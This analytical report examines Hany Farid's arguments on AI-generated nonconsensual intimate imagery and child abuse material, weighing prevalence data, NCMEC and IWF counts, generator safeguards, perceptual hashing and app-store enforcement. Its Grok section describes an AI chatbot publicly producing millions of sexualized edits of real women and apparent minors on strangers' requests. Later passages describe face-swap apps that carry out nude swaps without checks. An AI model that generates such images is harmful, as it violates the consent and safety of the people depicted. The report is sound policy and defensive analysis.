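# Hany Farid on nonconsensual intimate imagery, nudify apps and AI-generated child abuse material

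## Who Hany Farid is and the harms he describes

Hany Farid is a computer scientist at Dartmouth College who works in digital forensics, the study of whether a photograph, video or recording is authentic and, if not, how someone altered it. He was on the Dartmouth faculty from 1999 to 2019, spent seven years at the University of California, Berkeley, and returned in 2026, according to Dartmouth's directory page *Hany Farid* (2013, updated July 2026). Outside his field he is best known for helping to build PhotoDNA, software that recognizes copies of known child abuse images. Emanuel Maiberg writes in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)* (2026), a podcast page for the news site 404 Media, that every serious internet platform now uses it.

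Farid also studies AI-generated sexual images of adults and children. He holds that many companies play a part in producing these images, from the developers of image models to app stores and payment processors, and that each should answer for its part. Whether that demand is reasonable depends first on how much harm there is and who suffers it.

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or with software. Many people still call NCII "revenge porn". In *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, Farid (2024) calls that phrase a misnomer because it suggests that the women in the images did something that deserved revenge. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has generated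 or altered, and in this report it usually shows a real person. A nudify app is an app or website that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) shows the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, and AI can generate all or part of such an image.

Farid co-founded GetReal Security, a company that sells deepfake detection, so he has a commercial stake in public worry about fakes. His 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS Nexus* also discloses a seat on the board of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns against NCII, which formally ties him to one side of the policy debate. These interests are a reason to check his numbers, though they don't make him wrong.

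### From celebrities to anyone with a photo

The word "deepfake" comes from the screen name of a Reddit user who used the then-new technique to make NCII in 2017. Farid told the Senate that inserting a person into a sexual image took thousands of photos of them at that stage, which limited the threat to people with many pictures online, such as the actress Scarlett Johansson. Now one photo is enough, so anyone with a single picture online is at risk. He demonstrated this by putting his own face on a prison inmate in an orange jumpsuit, using a free service that blocks explicit material. He added that tools for making NCII can be found with a Google search.

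People who have used the tools describe much the same thing. For *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed ten Australian adults who had made, shared or threatened to make or share sexual deepfakes. One said he "just Googled it", picked a site from a list and put the picture in. Another was surprised at how easy it was. Several called what they did fun or banter, which supports Farid's objection to the word "revenge", though revenge is one of several motives found in research on teenagers.

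Farid cites a survey of 16,000 people in 10 countries, in which 2.2% (about 350 people) reported being a victim of NCII and 1.8% (about 290) reported creating it. He doesn't say in his testimony how the researchers recruited people or worded the questions. He uses the broad term NCII, but the 2.2% almost certainly covers only synthetic images. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a large multi-country survey, almost a quarter of respondents reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, and digitally altered images were the least common form. A rate of 2.2% for all kinds of NCII would be very hard to reconcile with those results.

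Farid calls the survey's figures "surely a lower bound", because many victims do not know that the images exist and many creators will not admit to making them. Both reasons are sound, and *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* raises the same two problems. But surveys can also overestimate rare events. If the true rate were 2%, one respondent in a hundred misreading the question or clicking carelessly could raise the result to 3%. The victim figure is probably too low, but "surely" is too strong.

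*Behind the Deepfake* (2024) describes a 2019 survey that asked a broader question and found a much higher figure. Of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, 14.1% reported abuse involving deepfakes or digitally altered images. The survey counted making, sharing or threatening to share an image, and it was not limited to AI. Men reported more victimization overall than women, which seems to conflict with Farid's description of victims as primarily women. Flynn and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that women make up about 99% of the people shown in pornographic deepfake videos online. Both findings can be true, because a survey can include threats and private images that never appear on a public site.

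Published prevalence rates vary too widely to rely heavily on any one figure. For adults, they range from about 1.8% to 14.1%, and Farid chose a figure near the low end. Surveys of teenagers differ even more. Flynn and colleagues cite one in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 reported sexual deepfake victimization, and another in which 36.3% of those aged 13 to 17 said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them.

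### Counting AI-generated child abuse material

Farid says that large-scale creation of AI-generated CSAM could normalize child sexual abuse in the minds of offenders. He says it could also overwhelm the CyberTipline, the US reporting system that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. He describes the tipline as already strained, citing 132,000 reports in 2010, over 4 million in 2015, 21 million in 2020 and 36 million in 2023.

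His series ends at a high point. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, according to Fight the New Drug, an anti-pornography advocacy group, which attributes the drop partly to a new feature for bundling reports of viral content. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million for 2025. Since a change in how reports are filed can remove millions of them in a year, the total is a poor measure of how much abuse occurs.

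The AI figures are even easier to misread. NCMEC logged 4,700 reports with a link to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. In July 2025 a New York Times article, which ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet*, put the first half of that year at 485,000 reports of AI-generated CSAM, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The full-year total in NCMEC's report was 1.5 million, but more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected CSAM in data it was collecting to train AI models. Those images may well be ordinary photographs of real crimes rather than AI-generated CSAM. Amazon's reports also had no information that could lead police to an offender or a victim.

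NCMEC has since changed its headline number. An early version of its web page *Generative AI (GAI)* repeated the 1.5 million figure. The later version gives "more than 400,000", which is too small to include Amazon's 1.1 million, and breaks that total down as follows.

| What the 2025 report concerned | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
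| Users attempting to generate it with an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| Other exploitation, such as through chatbots | 3,000+ |
| Some AI link, but too little information to tell what kind | 200,000+ |

The nature of about half of the smaller total is therefore unknown. NCMEC also states in its annual report that 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM, which matches the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. Most of those reports are in the fourth row, where a user fed an existing abuse file to an AI tool. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) notes that these figures count tips, not victims or images. The number of reports has grown since 2023 under any of these definitions,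 but 400,000 is about 2% of everything the CyberTipline received in 2025.

Farid feared that AI would swamp the tipline, but the biggest surge so far came from one company checking its own training data, which he did not have in mind. His point holds up better when applied to the work each report takes. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in the files had flagged just over 11,000. NCMEC had to sort the rest, and someone has to decide each time whether a child in the picture needs rescuing.

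The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds abuse imagery and gets it removed, instead counts individual images and videos. Its main AI figure includes only those realistic enough for UK law to treat them like photographs. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 such items for 2025, up 14% from the year before, and lists another 82 items, such as cartoons, separately. Videos account for the entire increase. The IWF found 13 AI videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, and placed 65% of the 2025 AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

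Excluding videos, the number of still images must have fallen in 2025, from about 7,000 to 4,586. It then rose sharply. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI images as criminal in the first half of 2026. (The article gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the IWF's own number, but this barely changes the comparison.) IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that AI accounted for 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF recorded in 2025. It also warns that one child may appear in many images, so none of these totals is a number of children.

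### Whether a synthetic image harms anyone

One could accept all of these counts and still doubt that they measure harm when no child was photographed or touched by an adult. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) discuss the most careful version of this argument, by the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Sterri. In 2018, before today's image generators, Moen and Sterri suggested that sexual material involving no real child may not be harmful in itself, and that access to it might keep some people from abusing children.

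A real child is often involved, though the first half of the argument depends on there being none. People use AI to make new images of known abuse victims, including children who escaped their abusers long ago, and to make sexual images out of innocent photos from social media. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, and says that in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) records 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from British under-18s who believed that someone had faked nude or sexual imagery of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. That count is based on what the children believed and covers any kind of manipulation, not only AI.

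Offenders can also extort children without a real abuse image. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research on reports of financial sexual extortion of children, which found that 11% of the reports where the offender's tactics were clear involved threats with fabricated sexual images of the child.

When the child in an image does not exist, the case for harm is indirect and depends largely on Farid's claim about normalization. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think that synthetic material may lead some users to worse material and may weaken the inhibitions of people who have not offended. Their best evidence is a 2022 study of CSAM users, in which those who viewed it more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. But this is a correlation among people who already used CSAM, and the same drive could equally explain both the heavier use and the attempts at contact.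 Ó Ciardha and colleagues also acknowledge population studies that link wider access to pornography with fewer sex offenses, though they find these hard to interpret, and they call the evidence tying harm-minimizing beliefs to offending "scant".

Normalization is therefore a plausible risk that nobody has yet demonstrated for AI images, and the substitution theory is no better supported. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that a harm-reduction program gives out measured doses under supervision, whereas people use AI-generated CSAM in private, in unlimited amounts, and can make it as extreme as they like. They put the burden of proof on anyone who calls it harmless, but leave room for research into tightly controlled synthetic material that is not CSAM and draws on no real child. One of the three, Rebecca Portnoff, is a vice president at Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and wrote in a personal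 capacity. Whichever theory is right, AI images strain investigators, who must spend as much time on a realistic image of an imaginary child as on a photograph until they work out which it is.

The evidence of harm to adult victims is more direct. Besides the ten perpetrators, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 15 people, 11 of them women, who had experienced sexual deepfake abuse. The victims described anxiety, depression, shame and social withdrawal, much as victims of real leaked images do. One woman, who worked with young people in a small town, feared for her job. She could not find out who had seen the pictures, and said that "the unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out". Fifteen interviews are enough to refute the claim that a fake hurts no one, but they cannot show how common such reactions are or how severe they typically are.

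The interviews also revealed a harm specific to fake images, which is having to prove that they are fake. One woman's abuser sent her the fakes and insisted they were of her and that no one else would know the difference. She dreaded explaining herself to a male police officer. Another woman found her likeness on a fake OnlyFans page that one of her managers had followed. When she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a side hustle.

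A reliable detector would have helped both women, but it would not have solved the whole problem. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position*, a paper for a major machine-learning conference. They separate harm to the viewer from harm to the person shown. A fake video of a politician harms viewers by deceiving them, and an "AI-generated" label does much to fix that. A sexual deepfake harms its subject because she did not consent to appearing that way, and that remains true when everybody knows the image is fake. People can still look at it, share it and humiliate her with it. Prominent forums for this material already routinely label it as fake.

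Farid's own field has paid little attention to sexual deepfakes. Qiwei and colleagues examined 39 widely cited technical papers on defending against deepfakes and found that 34 never mentioned sexual imagery, five mentioned it in passing, and none designed a defense for it. An employer or a police officer can use detection tools like those GetReal sells to learn that a picture is fake, but the tools can't take it down or stop someone from making another.

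## Safeguards in image generators and the matching of known images

Farid's chain of responsibility starts with academic researchers. His example is pix2pix, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley, that changes the look of a photograph, for instance from day to night. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator compares them with real ones. The generator adjusts its output until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two.

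Pix2pix soon became the basis of DeepNude, a $50 app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Farid (2022) writes in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* that DeepNude's creator withdrew it shortly after its 2019 release because of the outcry, and that several copycats quickly replaced it. Farid says in his Senate testimony that the people who made pix2pix "could and should have foreseen" this use.

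That judgment is harsh because it relies on hindsight. Pix2pix was a general tool for altering pictures, and it came out in late 2016, about a year before a Reddit user gave deepfakes their name. The criticism is much stronger against anyone who releases such a tool today.

Farid proposes that peer reviewers look for ethical and safety problems before publication, that researchers weigh the risks of open release against its benefits, and that universities require engineering students to take more ethics, history and philosophy. He also wants researchers to ask whether they should build a technology at all. Reviewers would have to know what to look for, though, and most of the deepfake-defense papers that Qiwei and colleagues examined never mention sexual imagery. Review can also come too late, because computer scientists often post their papers and code before a conference accepts them.

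Farid grants that open-source software greatly benefits other researchers, and it has benefited his own work. He and Sophie Nightingale used 400 faces from StyleGAN2, an open-source GAN, to study whether people can recognize synthetic faces. Participants judged 48.2% of faces correctly, about what they would get by guessing. Researchers also test deepfake detectors on collections such as FaceForensics++, whose makers produced some of the fakes with free face-swap software. Without open tools, outsiders would have to rely on what companies say about their own systems' abilities.

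### Open release and the lowest common denominator

Companies faced the same choice when they built text-to-image generators. Google at first declined to release its system. OpenAI gave a few thousand users access and blocked prompts for nudity, hate, violence or identifiable people, then widened access and relaxed some of these guardrails. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to everyone and, by Farid's account, with no guardrails. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, said users were responsible for whether they behaved ethically and legally. Farid calls this "spectacularly naive, cynical, or simply indifferent", depending on one's viewpoint.

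Farid argues that Stability AI, and later Elon Musk's image generator Grok, made the caution of Google and OpenAI largely irrelevant, because society is "at the mercy of the lowest common denominator". He is right that their caution can't stop a determined person. Anyone who has a file of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, can run the model on their own computer, and Stability AI can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. But the Grok episode suggests that the least careful company does not determine how much abuse takes place.

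Stable Diffusion also had a problem with its training data. Developers train such a model on captioned images, adding noise to each one until only noise remains and teaching the model to reverse the process. In late 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. The researchers found them with PhotoDNA and similar tools, without viewing any abuse material, and reported the web addresses to NCMEC and its Canadian counterpart so the images could be removed. The true number was probably higher, because these tools recognize only images already identified as CSAM. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline and released a cleaned version in 2024.

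A few hundred images among billions may have had little effect on what the models could produce. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* acknowledges that a model can also combine concepts it learned separately, so removing CSAM from the data is not enough. The company has since promised to keep images of children apart from adult sexual content in training, to check what users enter and what its models produce, and to release models in phases when the risks are unknown. These promises bring it much closer to OpenAI's original approach, but they don't affect the copies of Stable Diffusion already in circulation. The Stanford researchers also recommended checking future datasets against lists of known CSAM.

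### The Grok episode

Farid named Grok as one of the careless systems in 2024, more than a year before Grok became a scandal. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, the Elon Musk company that owns the social network X. On Christmas Eve 2025, Musk announced that Grok could now edit images and video, according to a summary of The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). An X user could reply to a stranger's photo asking Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

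Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

AFP's *UK woman felt 'violated, assaulted' by deepfake Grok images* (2026) describes one of the people in those images, Daisy Dixon, a philosophy lecturer at Cardiff University. Users had Grok alter photos she had posted of herself in gym clothes and a bikini, first changing her hair or makeup and later putting her in a thong and more sexual poses. Grok had some guardrails, since it did not carry out one user's request to show her in a "rape factory". It posted its pictures automatically, so she found many of them in the comments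 on her own page.

Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that a user had prompted Grok to write its widely quoted "apology" for an image of two young girls, and that xAI itself had said nothing. Some early coverage treated the chatbot's posts as admissions.

Three organizations estimated how many of the images were sexual. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) had Google's Gemini model label each image and checked 100 by hand. The New York Times used one AI model to find women and another to judge whether an image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample.

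| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of images examined | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | Jan 1 to Jan 7 | Dec 29 to Jan 8 |
| Number examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualized images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
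| Estimated total | None given | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The New York Times counted only women, which explains part of the gap between 41% and 65%. In the AI Forensics sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. If the same was true of CCDH's sample, women alone would account for about 53% of all images, still well above 41%. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what each group counted, since CCDH included images for swimwear alone and the New York Times called its estimate conservative. AI Forensics also looked at an earlier period, with six of its eight days falling before Musk's post.

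None of these figures is a count of nonconsensual images. CCDH did not examine the original photos, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, and Musk's picture of himself would have met its definition. Still, most of the images were probably nonconsensual. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster, although that includes all requests, even ordinary questions.

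The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to 23,338. Because the sample contained so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone, before counting errors in judging age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, nevertheless writes of "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets a legal definition. Bouchaud found only 30 images of young-looking women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000. At that rate, CCDH's total would have included about 7,000. Even by the lower estimate, Grok was publicly posting hundreds of such images a day.

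X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9, but those users could still use it to undress people in photos. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Farid told AFP the following week that these were "half measures" that users were easily getting around.

The evidence largely supports him. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the app and website could produce images of full nudity and sexual acts, and that on January 19 researchers were still finding Grok images of people they suspected were minors. *Grok generated around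 three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) adds that 29 of the 101 images of children that CCDH found were still public on January 15.

But the measures did have an effect on X itself, where AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of that drop must have come before X announced its full block, so the paywall or unannounced changes probably caused it.

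Later checks also found that Grok had been only partly fixed. In June, WIRED searched hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of sexualized fakes of real women, some photorealistic, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the prompts that WIRED tested, while Google's Gemini blocked one and carried out another. Researchers told WIRED that Grok's newer filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, but Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had not shown that its safeguards worked. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that campaigners have called for app stores to remove Grok and that a British MP is seeking a court order for permanent safeguards.

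All this counts against the "lowest common denominator" argument as a claim about the amount of abuse. Stable Diffusion had been public for more than three years when Grok's output rose fourteenfold in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were often far more explicit than a bikini picture, but Grok's output was still vastly larger. It rose because a popular platform made the editing effortless and published the results, and it fell when X restricted the feature. Some users may have moved to other tools, but nobody has measured how many.

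### What each safeguard can stop

Despite his pessimism about careless competitors, Farid wants every image generator to check prompts, check outputs, mark its images as synthetic and verify its users. He says he includes user verification because the other three safeguards are not infallible.

A prompt check uses a language model to read users' requests and block those that ask for NCII, CSAM or other illegal content. It works best against people who say plainly what they want, and less well against those who word their requests more carefully. Bouchaud found Grok carrying out openly sexual instructions about a photo that appeared to show a teenager, which even a crude check should have caught. The words may also be innocent in themselves, since "put me in a bikini" is abusive only if the photo isn't the user's own.

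In an output check, a second model examines the finished image before the user receives it and blocks anything that breaks the rules, so careful wording of the prompt is less help to the user. The model can recognize nudity fairly directly, but it can't tell whether the person shown consented. This matters most for a service like Grok, which Musk has said should allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans". The check must then tell an imaginary adult from a real one, which the participants in Farid's face study could not do. A service can avoid the problem by refusing to sexualize any uploaded photo, but this also blocks some adults who want to edit their own. If users had requested the New York Times' 1.8 million images, even a good filter that missed only 1% of them would have let 18,000 through.

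Provenance marks record where an image came from. Farid recommends the standard developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard combines information attached to the file, an invisible watermark in the picture, and a fingerprint that can identify the picture if someone removes the attached information. In his 2022 review, Farid notes that attached information is easy to remove and that a watermark is more durable. Tech Policy Press warns that skilled users can also make a real photo look synthetic or a synthetic one look real.

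A reliable watermark could save investigators a lot of time by automatically flagging many of the AI-generated files that NCMEC staff now have to identify themselves. Investigators would still have to treat an unmarked image as possibly real, and a marked one may be an altered photograph of a real child. A watermark also does not prevent anyone from making an image, and it does little for an adult who is humiliated even when viewers know the image is fake.

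Know your customer (KYC) rules, which Farid borrows from banking, would require a service to verify its users' identities. He expects this to deter some people and help the police find others. Grok's users made their requests in public, but most did not show who they were, so their behavior is weak evidence that exposure doesn't deter people. Among those who asked Grok for images, Bouchaud found a face in 30.2% of profile pictures and a first name in 27% of usernames. X's paywall, which tied image requests to a payment, sharply reduced the number of images, though the price alone could explain the drop.

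KYC would require a service to hold identity records for millions of people who have done nothing wrong, and a leak could expose what each of them had made. The provenance system that Farid supports lets creators stay anonymous, partly to protect photojournalists in dangerous places. He doesn't say in his testimony how a KYC rule would handle creators who need anonymity.

All four safeguards depend on a company controlling the user's access to the model. Once the weights are public, a user can run the model at home, where no company reads the prompt, looks at the result or asks for a name. A developer can include a filter or a watermark in the software, but the user can remove them. The developer can therefore rely only on work done before release, such as cleaning the training data, testing the model for abuse and deciding whether to publish the weights. For people willing to set up their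 own software, Farid's "lowest common denominator" is a fair description.

### Matching known images

PhotoDNA, which Farid helped Microsoft build, works on images that already exist. It uses perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the file. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not work, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.

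In a simplified version of the method, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of nine gray squares and measures the brightness of each, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It then calculates the average brightness and creates a nine-digit fingerprint by writing 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.

| Image | Brightness of the nine squares | Average | Fingerprint |
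|---|---|---|---|
| Known image | 200, 190, 60, 180, 115, 50, 170, 80, 40 | 120.6 | 110100100 |
| Recompressed copy | 205, 188, 66, 176, 124, 52, 174, 77, 45 | 123.0 | 110110100 |
| Newly generated image | 70, 210, 90, 60, 200, 220, 150, 40, 180 | 135.6 | 010011101 |

Recompression changed every brightness value, but the copy's fingerprint differs from the original's in only one place, while the new image's differs in five. If the software accepts up to two differences as a match, it matches the copy but not the new image. A higher limit would catch more heavily edited copies but would also flag more innocent pictures. Nine binary digits allow only 512 fingerprints, so real systems use much longer ones to distinguish unrelated photos.

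To use fingerprinting against CSAM, an organization such as NCMEC confirms that an image is abusive and adds its fingerprint to a list. A platform computes the fingerprint of each upload and compares it with the list, so it can block known material without keeping a collection of illegal pictures. In Scientific American's 2026 interview *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says this works "fairly well" for photographs of real children because the same images and videos circulate over and over. Confirming an image once can therefore let platforms block thousands of later uploads.

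A newly generated image has no fingerprint on any list. Farid told Scientific American that even if a platform catches one image, he "can make 100 more in the next 30 seconds". That is 200 a minute, close to the average of 190 sexualized images a minute that CCDH estimated for Grok as a whole. Someone would have to find and confirm each image before the software could block it, and by then the user could have made thousands more. Loosening the match would not help, because the new images are not altered copies of known ones.

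In 2024 Farid asked social media companies to build a global shared database of identified NCII, as they had done for CSAM and terrorist content. By 2026 he doubted that hash matching could keep up with AI-generated NCII. The two positions are compatible, because his 2024 proposal was meant only to stop people from re-uploading identified images. That would still help a woman whose former partner keeps reposting the same fake, or a girl whose classmates pass one picture around, but it would do very little against a stranger who makes a new image every time.

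An NCII list is also harder to run than a CSAM list. A sexual image of a child is illegal whoever posts it, but some adults consent to such images of themselves, so someone has to establish whether the person consented before adding the image's hash to the list. Hash matching may be more useful inside image generators. Offenders often feed existing CSAM files to AI tools, and a generator that compared uploads with the list of known CSAM could refuse some of those files. For AI-generated NCII, Farid has largely given up on chasing individual images: "You can't go after the content. You have to go after infrastructure".

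## App stores, payment processors and hosting companies

Farid wants to target infrastructure because new images appear faster than anyone can remove them, and because victims now have to find and report the images themselves. The people who sell the tools are easier to reach because they need customers, computers and a way to get paid, and a small number of companies supply most of these. In his interview with Scientific American, he pointed to the "couple dozen" companies that host the material, the Apple and Google app stores, and Visa, MasterCard and PayPal.

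These companies are intermediaries that supply services others rely on to make and post the images. Pressure on them can work only if they can tell an abusive tool from a harmless one, and if a seller who loses their services ends up worse off instead of just moving to another store or host. The burden on people who use the same services lawfully must also be tolerable. Farid argues these points only briefly. The best evidence on them comes from app stores, because Apple and Google review apps before listing them and take a share of what users pay.

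### Whether to ban face-swap apps

Face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another person's body, can be used to make jokes about friends or pornographic fakes of them. In August 2024 Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media saw a Reddit ad for one that charged $20 a month, and about five minutes later he had used it to make a convincing pornographic deepfake. As he recounts in *Apple’s “Dual Use” Face Swap Problem*, Reddit removed the ad and Apple removed the app only after he contacted them. Developers of these apps leave the sexual use off their app store pages and advertise it elsewhere.

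Farid told Maiberg that Apple would always have this problem as long as it allowed face-swap apps. He said it should "probably" ban them because "the vast majority of use cases is to create nonconsensual sexual imagery". He also suggested a milder fix, which is to make users take a live photo of themselves and swap only that face.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected 420 apps by searching the two stores for "face swap". They tested the 155 that worked and let the user supply both the face and the body. They gave each app four pairs of AI-generated pictures, each with a clothed person and a nude one, covering men and women with light and dark skin. All four swaps went through in 109 apps, while 16 apps refused some and 30 refused all of them. Half of the 16 failed only on people with dark skin. None of the store descriptions mentioned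 nudity, so a reviewer who only read them would not have learned that the apps could make nude images.

But an app's capability doesn't show what most people do with it. The best evidence on use comes from a different kind of tool, the "Spaces" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Spaces let anyone try a model in a browser for free. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up their own image-editing Spaces and logged a week of requests, returning an error message each time instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the uploaded picture. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor.

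This is a majority, though not obviously a "vast" one, and it may not apply to phone apps. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they did not market their Spaces as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because people refused by other services may seek out unmoderated ones, and since every request failed, one persistent user could have sent many rewordings of the same request. The researchers logged no accounts, so they can't tell how many people took part. They also don't know how many of the people pictured were real.

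Daffalla and colleagues cite a 2024 report that 96% of deepfakes are nonconsensual and sexual, but a count of deepfakes in circulation would miss the swaps that friends send each other and delete. The most popular app in their own sample has more than 100 million Android installs, and it is unlikely that most of those users wanted pornography. Farid's premise may well be true of apps that advertise on porn sites, but it remains a guess for face-swap apps in general.

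A ban would also be a bigger step for Apple than he suggests. He argued that it would not be far from Apple's existing policy against adult apps, but AppleInsider points out that Apple tolerates pornography in apps that also serve other purposes, such as X.

The 30 apps that blocked every nude swap show that developers can prevent the worst use and keep the rest. Google requires apps that offer generative AI to block restricted content, and 59% of the Android apps failed the test. Apple had no such specific rule, and 80% of its apps failed. The rule may not explain the whole gap, but the difference is a reason to try a similar rule at Apple before banning the category. Farid's live-photo requirement would stop more abuse, including sexualized pictures without nudity that a filter might let through. It would also end swaps of friends' and relatives' faces, which 29% of the apps advertise.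 But it would protect only the person whose face is used. As 404 Media has argued on behalf of sex workers, every deepfake involves at least two people, and the performer whose body is used has not consented either.

### What Apple and Google remove

The fullest counts of nudify apps are in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* and its follow-up, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (both 2026), by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project (TTP). TTP's researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women and tried to undress them with each app's free features. If an app had none, they judged it by the templates it displayed.

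| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How TTP found the apps | Searches for terms like "nudify" and "undress", plus a list from CNBC | Top ten results for each of seven search terms |
| Apps that could undress women, Apple | 47 | 18 of 46 |
| Apps that could undress women, Google | 55 | 20 of 49 |
| Lifetime downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
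| Apps Apple removed | 28 (27 by TTP's count) | 15 |
| Apps Google removed | 31 | 7 |

The January figures cover 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. In April TTP found that the stores were leading people to such apps. Apple placed ads for nudify apps at the top of the results for three searches, Google showed a carousel of them, and both stores' autocomplete suggested new search terms that led to more. Thirty-one of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors.

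The download and revenue totals overstate the abuse because they include all harmless use of these apps, and TTP counted some apps that would produce bikini images but not nudes. By comparison, Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports almost 60 million Google Play downloads of the apps that failed Daffalla and colleagues' test.

Sherman (2026) reports in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* a later TTP finding that the two companies made $3.9 billion from nudify apps "such as Grok". Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so users would have had to spend at least $13 billion, more than 100 times the revenue TTP reported in April. The $3.9 billion is more likely to be total user spending on a much wider group of apps, including general-purpose ones like Grok. Sherman directs campaigns at UltraViolet, which wants state attorneys general to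 take the app stores to court.

Based on TTP's January figures, the two companies' combined share would be at most about $35 million over the apps' lifetime. That fits the view in iDrop News' *Apple Is Losing the Battle against Deepfake AI Image Apps* that the income is trivial to Apple and that the real problem is the volume of submissions. Apple rejected almost 1.7 million in 2022. Still, TTP found many of these apps by searching for "nudify", and Apple's staff could run the same search every day.

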